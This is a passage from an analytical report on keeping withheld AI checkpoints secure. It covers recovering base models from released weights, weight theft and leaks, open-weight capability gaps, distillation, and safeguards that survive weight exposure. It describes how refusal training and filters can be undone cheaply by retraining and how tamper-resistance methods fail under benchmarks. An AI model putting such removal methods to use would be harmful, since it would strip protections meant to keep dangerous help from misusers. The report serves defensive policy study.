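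The developer could also make leaks traceable by putting a different invisible mark in each employee's or tester's copy. Biddle and colleagues discussed this for films and music, where making an individual copy for every customer would be expensive. It would be more practical with 50 holders, and it might deter an insider who worried about getting caught. But tracing a leak doesn't undo it, and people who obtain several marked copies can sometimes combine them to damage the marks.

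A withheld checkpoint is more like HDCP's master key than anything on a DVD, because only a few people held the key and it never went into a product.

| What the owner relies on | Who has it | What a break gives everybody | What the owner can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in one AACS player | Owners of that player | Access to films already released | Revoke the keys for future films |
| HDCP master key | A few people at the licensing authority | Valid keys for new devices | Move manufacturers to a new version |
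| Safeguards in open weights | Everyone who downloads the model | A version that doesn't refuse | Build better safeguards into the next model |
| A withheld checkpoint | Some of the developer's staff | A version from before refusal training | Protect the next checkpoint better |

Revoking AACS keys was useful because pirates wanted future films, and the industry controlled which keys would work on those. Someone who has a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer, so revocation can't protect a leaked checkpoint, just as it couldn't protect the films released in 2006.

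The people who guarded the HDCP master key may not have done anything wrong. According to a forum discussion titled *HDCP master key is valid, encryption is now "only token protection"*, one of the researchers who found the original flaw thought somebody had probably worked the key out from devices, because so few people at the licensing authority knew it. If so, the authority kept the key out of every product but sold enough information for outsiders to calculate it. A developer that publishes a finished model and withholds its base model runs a similar risk, since the finished weights came from the base weights and still contain most of the information in them.

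## How a withheld checkpoint stops being secret

A developer that withholds a base model may hope to keep secret its exact weights, the behaviour they produce, or the knowledge in them. Outsiders can get some of these without the others, so it matters which one a safety claim depends on.

The exact weights are the numbers in one particular file. Behaviour is how the model responds to any given text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and two models behave alike if they assign similar probabilities after the same text. Knowledge is the facts and skills the model learned in training, such as how a virus enters a cell or how to find a flaw in a web browser.

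Two files can differ in almost every number and still produce identical behaviour. A simple layer of a neural network computes

y = a₁g(w₁x) + a₂g(w₂x) + … + aₙg(wₙx)

where x is the input, g is a fixed function, and the a's and w's are weights. Adding the terms in a different order gives the same y, but the weights then sit in different places in the file. A layer with only ten terms has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. Someone who reproduces a model's behaviour therefore hasn't necessarily found its weights.

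Models can also contain the same knowledge but behave differently. A base model may contain the same knowledge of chemistry as the finished model made from it, but the base model continues any text it is given, while the finished model refuses to discuss nerve agents.

The exact weights matter to a researcher who wants to compare a model before and after training, and to a rival who wants to skip the cost of pretraining. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that has the relevant knowledge and doesn't refuse to share it. The public can therefore learn very little about its own safety from knowing that nobody outside the company has the base weights.

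### What the finished model already contains

Refusal training doesn't require a model to forget anything. To decline a question about nerve agents but answer one about pesticides, the model has to know enough chemistry to tell them apart. Developers also want the finished model to stay good at everything else, and many of them build this wish into the training. In the reinforcement learning stage, they commonly maximise

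reward − β × D

where D measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model they started with, and β sets how heavily to penalise the movement. Training then favours small changes that earn the reward. A model that learns to refuse this way ends up close to its predecessor on most other text, and most of what the predecessor knew is still there.

Researchers found early support for this in 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. A thousand examples can't teach a model much about the world, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that it had learned almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly taught it a style. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects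 of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked inside small models trained on artificial tasks. They found that further training usually left the original ability in place and added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the model used it.

Those models were weak or tiny, but companies still act as though safeguards hide dangerous abilities rather than remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

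The 2023 picture needs one correction because, according to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of models' improvement now comes after pretraining. Someone planning misuse may therefore do better with the finished model than with the base model, if they can remove the refusals.

A released model can help outsiders recover or approximate a checkpoint that the developer withheld. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024), Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed that outsiders can sometimes recover pre-alignment weights from published models derived from them. In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researcher Jack Morris approximated the withheld base version of the smaller gpt-oss model. He stressed that he had matched its behaviour, with some error, and not its weights (VentureBeat, 2025).

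For arrangement B, where the developer publishes a finished model and withholds the base, this means that different claims about what outsiders lack have to be judged separately. After August 2025, OpenAI could still say that outsiders lacked the gpt-oss base weights, but not that they lacked anything resembling the smaller base model. Its claim about biological risk still held because it rested on OpenAI's own tests of non-refusing versions, not on withholding the base model.

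A developer that relies on keeping a base model secret should find out how closely a capable outsider can approximate it starting from the published model.

Closed developers don't have this problem in the same form, since they publish no weights to work backwards from. They do have to worry about someone stealing the checkpoint.

### How hard weights are to steal

The usual standard for judging weight security is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It lists 38 ways of attacking a developer, including bribery, stolen passwords, tampered hardware and physical break-ins. It also describes five classes of attacker and five matching levels of security. A developer at level 3 can probably stop a class 3 attacker, but shouldn't expect to stop a class 4 attacker.

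| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
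| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The classes differ in more than money. RAND assumes that an agency in class 4 can tap communications networks and has legal protection at home, while one in class 5 has access and tools that it has built up over decades. Nevo and colleagues thought that AI companies could not reach level 5 at the time and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

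AI is already making RAND's dollar figures out of date. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 study of Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) whose weights anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, which is RAND's entire budget for an amateur attacker. Breaking into an AI company takes much more than one browser flaw, but a security level that a company reached in 2024 may stop a smaller range of attackers now.

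In 2026 the leading developers mostly publish security targets and lists of controls, which makes it hard to place them on RAND's scale. Google recommends security a little above level 2 for models that help with chemical or biological weapons, which would leave a well-funded criminal gang with a reasonable chance of stealing the model. An outsider can't easily tell from OpenAI's list of controls which attackers it expects to stop. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 with a standard that covers most attackers outside the best-resourced governments. This resembles level 3, but RAND's third class of attackers includes insiders, and Anthropic excluded the sophisticated ones.

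None of this is a tested result, so a developer can follow its own list perfectly and still not know whether ten skilled people with $1 million could break in.

One of Anthropic's 2025 measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. Because weights are so large, this makes them slow to copy out. At a hypothetical cap of one megabyte per second, the larger gpt-oss model would take about 18 hours and the largest K2-Horizon model almost nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit does little against an employee who has permission to move the file or a thief who carries off a disk.

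An old base model should be easier to protect than the finished model, which has to run on thousands of chips in several data centres, maintained by many engineers. But researchers want to use earlier checkpoints too, and research clusters often have looser rules than the machines that serve customers.

### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known AI model leak involved pre-alignment weights. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the whole set on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded too many for this to contain the leak. By mid-March, a group at Stanford had trained the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions for less than $600.

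LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and there is no public evidence that the leak led to a catastrophe. Meta released the base version of its successor, Llama 2, for download that July. But the leak showed that an application form offers little protection once many people have the file, and that outsiders can quickly add the missing stages of training.

A smaller leak followed in January 2024, when an unfamiliar model appeared online and users noticed that it closely resembled one from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, which could help Mistral trace the leak. In both this case and LLaMA's, the file apparently came from someone the developer or its customer had trusted with it, rather than from hackers.

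In October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and traced it to a known criminal group. Later that month, attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to reach Fireworks' own development systems.

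The stolen material included some intermediate checkpoints. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, reports that Fireworks found the attackers had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The "secrets" are passwords and similar credentials. Yang's *Fireworks AI Updates Its Security Notice* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's 9 November bulletin, also lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. The reports differ on timing. Claims Journal connects the incomplete models to the first breach, whereas Greig connects the stolen datasets and other AI-related data to the second.

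These were customers' models, probably mostly open-weight models partway through training for some business task, and nothing public suggests that they were dangerous. The attackers may not even have wanted them. Fireworks linked the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and resell the access. Google's security researchers have seen LLMjacking run up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. If the attackers were looking for access to resell, they took the unfinished weights only incidentally, and a developer can't assume that a checkpoint won't be stolen just because few people would look for it.

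The company's first notice was also too optimistic. On 9 October, by Yang's account, Fireworks had confirmed only that attackers had reached stored credentials, and saw no sign that they had reached account or model data. A month later it knew otherwise. One customer, the software company Notion, heard about the incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that its own customers' data might be affected. For several weeks, then, Fireworks could have sincerely said that no weights had left its systems, and it might have been wrong. Developers who promise to withdraw a safety claim after a leak need to allow for a similar delay in discovering the leak.

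Two other cases from October 2026 involved leading closed developers, and neither company found that anyone had taken weights. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A recording device can't copy a checkpoint, but it could pick up a discussion of training methods, which might help a rival build its own model.

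Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact details but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both accounts could be true if the agents got into the business systems quickly but nowhere near the weights. Developers should keep the two separate, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's barrier between them withstood a serious attempt or the researchers never tested it.

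The apparent absence of weight thefts at these companies is weak evidence that none happened. A state agency that copied a model would keep quiet about it and might leave no trace. The victim could keep quiet too, since the laws and codes that require developers to secure their weights don't always require them to report a theft publicly. The public record is missing the most skilful attacks, as it is for secret ciphers. It also leaves out every attempt that good security stopped, so nobody can calculate a reliable yearly rate from it.

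### How the number of copies matters

A developer still needs some estimate of how long the secret will last, and the number of copies has a large effect on it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each copy of a checkpoint has a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. One leak is enough to end the secret, so with k copies the chance that it survives three years is

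0.995^(3k)

The chance that the checkpoint stays secret for three years is 98.5% with a single copy, about 74% with 20 copies, and about 5% with 200. The chance of keeping the secret falls to 50% after about 138 copy-years, which is almost seven years for 20 copies and about eight months for 200.

A figure of 200 is plausible. The K2-Horizon team's schedule would leave about 90 checkpoints from its flagship's pretraining, not counting the backups in Amazon's cloud. The earliest ones would be too weak to worry about, but a developer with similar habits and a dangerous model might still have dozens of files to protect, plus the copies on researchers' own machines.

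Copies tend to leak together rather than independently, because one stolen administrator's password or one compromised cloud provider can expose all of them. In the extreme case, where every copy leaks or none does, and each still has a 0.5% yearly chance of leaking, the secret survives three years with probability 98.5% whether there are 20 copies or 200. In that case the formula, which assumes independence, greatly overstates the danger of having many copies.

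It can also make a small number look too safe, if the 0.5% covers only accidents to individual copies, such as a lost disk. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that someone steals credentials that unlock everything. The chance of surviving three years becomes

0.95³ × 0.995^(3k)

or about 63% for 20 copies. Deleting 19 of them raises it only to about 84%, and deleting all but one can never raise it above 86%, because the shared password is now the main risk. A developer in this position should fix the password before it tidies up the files. The Fireworks breaches were of this shared kind, since one set of internal credentials opened a number of customers' accounts.

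Attackers also look for the weakest copy. If 19 copies sit in a vault and the twentieth sits on a contractor's server, an average rate is accurate for neither location, and a thief who fails at the vault can try the contractor next. The rate also won't stay constant. It would rise for every copy at once if a government decided it wanted the model or news got out that the model could do something remarkable.

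The calculation is still useful for comparing arrangements, though it isn't a measurement. It shows that a developer can often lower its risk of a leak by deleting checkpoints it doesn't need. It also shows that "we have never had a leak" is weak evidence, because a developer with 20 copies and the rates in the first version would get through a year without a leak about 90% of the time.

### When somebody else publishes the same ability

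The danger of a withheld checkpoint comes from what it can do, and other companies may train and publish a model with the same ability. Keeping the checkpoint secret would then no longer protect anyone, even if its file is well secured.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, he took its score on a general index of AI ability and found the first publicly available closed model to match it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model scored 368.

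The gap shrinks with each new open release and then grows by a day every day until the next, so its size depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that, at release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175. He also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A withheld checkpoint could therefore be further ahead of open models than his dates imply.

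Other measurements give different answers, partly because they test different abilities. Epoch AI put the gap in general ability at four months on average for the first part of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Behind the best closed models by |
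|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The range in AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. For open models released during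 most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Some of the shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model for a test they have studied, so the private figure is probably closer to the real difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well short of the strongest closed American ones. CAISI and the other sources agree that open models are behind, but even ten months is short compared with the years for which a developer might want to keep a checkpoint secret.

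Rivals can save some of the work through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it learns to give similar ones. They don't need the other model's weights for this, because a closed developer sells its model's answers to millions of people. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that six companies based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

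Distillation copies a model's behaviour and some of its knowledge, but not its weights. It should also transfer some abilities better than others. If a model reliably refuses to discuss pathogens, a rival can learn little about pathogens from its answers. General skill at programming or planning transfers more easily, because the model readily demonstrates it. The rival can then train its own model on ordinary scientific text to add the dangerous subject. Refusals therefore slow distillation in the most sensitive areas, but they don't prevent rivals from copying the general ability.

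Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a withheld model whose abilities later appeared in another model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in making the release of open models look careless. But AISI had already reported that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of other recent open models, including GLM-5.2.

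Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders time, and they seem to have used it well. But Anthropic could not control how long they had, because that depended on when its rivals released comparable models. Such a release could make the claim "criminals have no model that can do this" false even if nobody stole Mythos Preview's weights. Defenders who plan around a withheld model should therefore watch what other developers are about to publish as closely as they watch the security of the withheld weights.

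A public model may be more convenient than a stolen checkpoint. A thief has to find somewhere to run an enormous checkpoint, while a public model comes with instructions and a choice of companies that will host it. AISI estimated that one run of a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models within about a year.

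If an open-weight developer withholds only its base model, rivals can make the secret pointless even faster by releasing theirs. Anyone can now download the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro or the K2-Horizon checkpoints, so someone who wants a capable model from before refusal training probably no longer has a reason to want the withheld gpt-oss base models.

Rivals also change how long a developer needs its secret to last. Suppose that, in the invented example, an equally dangerous open-weight model will appear after seven months. The withheld checkpoint then has to stay secret only until that model appears. The chance that it does is about 94% with 20 copies and 56% with 200, compared with 74% and 5% over three years. The developer's record on leaks would look better, but only because everyone would have the ability by then anyway.

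That shorter period applies only if rivals publish models with the dangerous ability, and the figures above are for general skill and hacking. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to anything else. If other developers removed material on pathogens from their training text and one developer did not, that developer's old base model might remain the best source of that knowledge for years, and the developer would have to keep every copy secure for that whole time.

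## Safeguards that still work when the weights are exposed

A developer would not need to keep earlier checkpoints secret if they couldn't help anyone do serious harm. Three approaches aim for a safety claim that holds even if the weights are exposed, and they differ in whether they produce a dangerous earlier checkpoint.

| What the developer does | Dangerous copy left to hide |
|---|---|
| Filters dangerous material out of the training text | None, if the filter caught nearly all of it |
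| Hardens the finished model against retraining | The copy from before the hardening, and the checkpoints before that |
| Retrains a copy to be as dangerous as possible, and releases the model only if that copy falls short of a danger threshold | None, if the test was good enough |

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training text

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed public tests of data filtering. The researchers tested whether removing a dangerous subject from a model's training data would keep the model from learning it when someone with the weights later tried to train it on that subject. As a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, they used published biology that is harmless in itself but related to the dangerous kind.

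Their collection held more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work. The filter has two stages, so most documents need only a quick check. A program first searches each document for technical terms that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training text. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document is about the unwanted biology. The filter discards a document if that probability is above a chosen threshold.

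The word list would not flag a news story that mentions a pathogen once. A hospital's hygiene manual might contain a dozen of the listed terms, and the classifier would have to recognise it as harmless. The classifier used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

The main comparison is between three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first saw unfiltered text. For the second, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The third used the same filtered pretraining text, but its mid-training text went through both the word list and the classifier, which removed about 5% of those documents instead of 9%. The crude word list therefore contributed more to the headline results than the classifier, which mainly kept harmless text from being removed.

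A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. So the researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the harder version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

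O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They found that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected only after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly weakened the protections added after pretraining.

### What a filtered run leaves to hide

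If a document is never in the training text, no checkpoint can learn from it. This is true of the base model, a copy saved a week into pretraining, and a helpful-only version made at the end, as long as nobody adds the material back at a later stage. A claim that the model lacks certain knowledge can therefore pass the publication test, because publishing an earlier checkpoint wouldn't give anyone that knowledge.

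O'Brien and colleagues published their code and their models, including the unfiltered one, so the release is weaker evidence for filtering than it sounds. They could publish the unfiltered model because the subject was a harmless stand-in and all the models were weaker than others already available. A company with a frontier model and real weapons knowledge in its training text would have to be more careful with the unfiltered version.

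They did withhold the documents that the filter had removed. Those documents would be convenient for someone who wanted to retrain the model, since they are already sorted. But they came from text that other people can also obtain, so a leak would mostly save an attacker time. Keeping them secret is therefore much less important than keeping a capable base model secret.

Filtering has to cover the whole training run to have this benefit. If a developer filters the pretraining text but adds unfiltered scientific papers in mid-training, the later checkpoints will contain knowledge that was kept out of the earlier ones. If it starts filtering only with its next model, it still has to guard the previous model's checkpoints. If it also trains an unfiltered version for vetted scientists, it has to guard that version too.

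### What filtering doesn't prevent

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps of retraining isn't much. In those steps, the model saw about one token on the missing subject for every 1,800 tokens in its original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with a suitable dataset could undo this filtering for less than $100 of computing.

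Assembling the dataset may be the harder part of defeating the filter. Making the harmless stand-in data and its test questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. An expert who could write it would already know much of what they wanted from the model, so filtering should protect better against novices. However, a patient novice might collect passable material without understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues don't know how good such a collection would have to be, so it is very uncertain how hard the filter would be to defeat.

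A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. They point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. But human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models. If they are right, a filtered model with a search engine would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one.

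Filtering helps little against harms that need no rare knowledge. Other researchers have removed abusive text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise scientific facts from a few documents but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, from almost anywhere. *International AI Safety Report*, an update on safeguards by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), also reports that filtering seems to work better against complex harms such as weapons development than against offensive text.

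Hacking is a difficult case because finding a flaw to fix it takes largely the same skills as finding one to exploit it, and those skills grow out of ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Until someone answers it, a developer can't assume that filtering would make the early checkpoints of a strong programming model safe to publish.

### Tests on real weapons knowledge and larger models

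Shortly after O'Brien and colleagues published their results, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the remaining text. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering reduced the models' accuracy above random guessing by 33%, and it preserved useful abilities. For example, on a four-option test where guessing would earn 25%, a model that would have scored 55% would score about 45%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the model would keep about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so a developer with this result couldn't say that its checkpoints lacked the knowledge.

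Filtering individual tokens may work better than filtering whole documents. A long, harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a document filter has to keep or remove all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent reduction in computing was only about 30-fold.

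Rathi and Radford also found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model. This is evidence against the common worry that a model has to understand a subject to know when to refuse questions about it. A developer can therefore probably filter the training text and still train the model to refuse, at least for a subject as easy to recognise as medicine.

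In these experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew. But the factor of 7,000 compares filtered and unfiltered models of the same size, and a larger filtered model can still contain more knowledge of the forbidden subject than a smaller one. A developer that wants to publish its checkpoints should care about the absolute amount of that knowledge, because it determines how much help someone misusing the model would get.

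The least encouraging result comes from protein language models, which predict missing parts of proteins much as a text model predicts words. Maiwald and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely affected their performance on other proteins. On one test, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. But most of the measured loss came from a single family of viruses, so the filter gave much less protection than the average suggests.

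Retraining restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, but was only about $80 even for the largest model. Biologists share protein sequences in public databases, so data scarcity, which might protect a filtered text model, doesn't help much here. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but doesn't last against someone with the relevant data. Anyone who filters a model should therefore report how hard the missing data would be to get, as well as how much retraining the model withstood.

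A poorly designed filter can also fail outright. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective for that model. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to find it. A company could publish these figures without releasing any weights.

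*DETER* (2026) examines whether developers could use the dangerous text to make a model harder to retrain on that subject, instead of discarding it. They would do this during pretraining. If they started only halfway through, the checkpoints saved before then might not resist retraining, and the developers would have to keep them secret or delete them.

### Knowledge in a part that the developer can remove

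Filtering gives every user a model with the same abilities, but a vaccine laboratory may need virology knowledge that other users shouldn't have. Training a second frontier model for the laboratory would cost far too much. To avoid this, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to confine each dangerous subject to a part of the model that the developer can switch off. AE Studio did the work with Anthropic.

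Their method adds small modules to every layer of the network, one for each subject. The output of such a layer is

E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + mₙEₙ(x)

where x is the input, E₁ is the general part of the layer, and E₂ to Eₙ are the modules. Each m is 1 if the developer leaves that module on and 0 if the developer removes it. When the model reads about virology during training, it uses both the general part and the virology module to predict the next token, but the module does more of the learning. In the main experiment, the general weights learned from only about half of the batches of specialised text. Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mostly in its own module, and deleting the module takes most of it away.

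Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. By keeping or removing each module, they could get 16 combinations of subjects from a single training run. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, including when they tried to restore the knowledge with a small amount of retraining. The method also matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

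The modular model did better than filtering when many documents had no label. With labels on only half the data, it performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through. Filtering lets unlabelled dangerous text affect the whole model, but much of what the modular model learns from such text still ends up in the right module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier version of the idea and reports the same tendency.

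The drawback of this design for a developer that wants to stop relying on secrecy is that the complete model, like every checkpoint saved with its modules, still contains the dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest. The published model would resist retraining about as well as a filtered one, but the developer would keep a version with the virology still in it. If that version leaked, the published model's resistance would no longer matter.

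The researchers also tested an alternative in which the developer trains the main model on filtered text and then teaches each dangerous subject to a small add-on. The main run's checkpoints contain only what the filter missed about these subjects, so only the add-ons need protection. This worked about as well as the modules in most of the tests. It did worse when the researchers switched on several add-ons together, and it was no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. A developer has to weigh these weaknesses against having far fewer dangerous files.

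*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes another method, which moves hazardous knowledge in an already trained model into sections that can be removed. The original model, and any checkpoints the developer kept from its training, would still have that knowledge spread throughout.

Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't applied the modular method to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

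### Hardening the finished weights

If a developer has already trained its model on unfiltered data, it is too late for filtering to help, but the developer can still try to harden the finished weights against retraining, as in arrangement C.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen hardening methods and found two main strategies. Some methods try to prevent retraining from teaching the model harmful behaviour. Others let the retraining succeed but try to make the model lose its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker ends up with something useless. Several methods from both groups have the developer simulate an attack during training and minimise

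L(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer plans to release, and L is low when those weights are safe and useful. θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack, and R is high when the attack achieves what an attacker would want. λ sets how much resistance to attack counts relative to ordinary performance.

The developer has to choose the simulated attack before release, and the real attacker can choose a different one afterwards. Testing a method against the attack it was built for will therefore make it look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing such methods often report resistance to thousands of retraining examples or more, but in other researchers' tests even the best methods lasted only several hundred steps.

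In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test to make these comparisons fairer. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five hardened versions of one of Meta's Llama models. They scored how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and ignored any result where tampering lowered the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth. Every model, including the hardened versions, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The hardening methods that the researchers applied themselves also mostly failed.

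Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with finished ones. Any difference in resistance went in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3, so a developer shouldn't assume that withholding its base model deprives attackers of the easier starting point.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen methods on four models, in 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one method kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in some runs the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, as the defenders had hoped. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current methods can delay an attack, but that developers shouldn't yet treat them as lasting protection.

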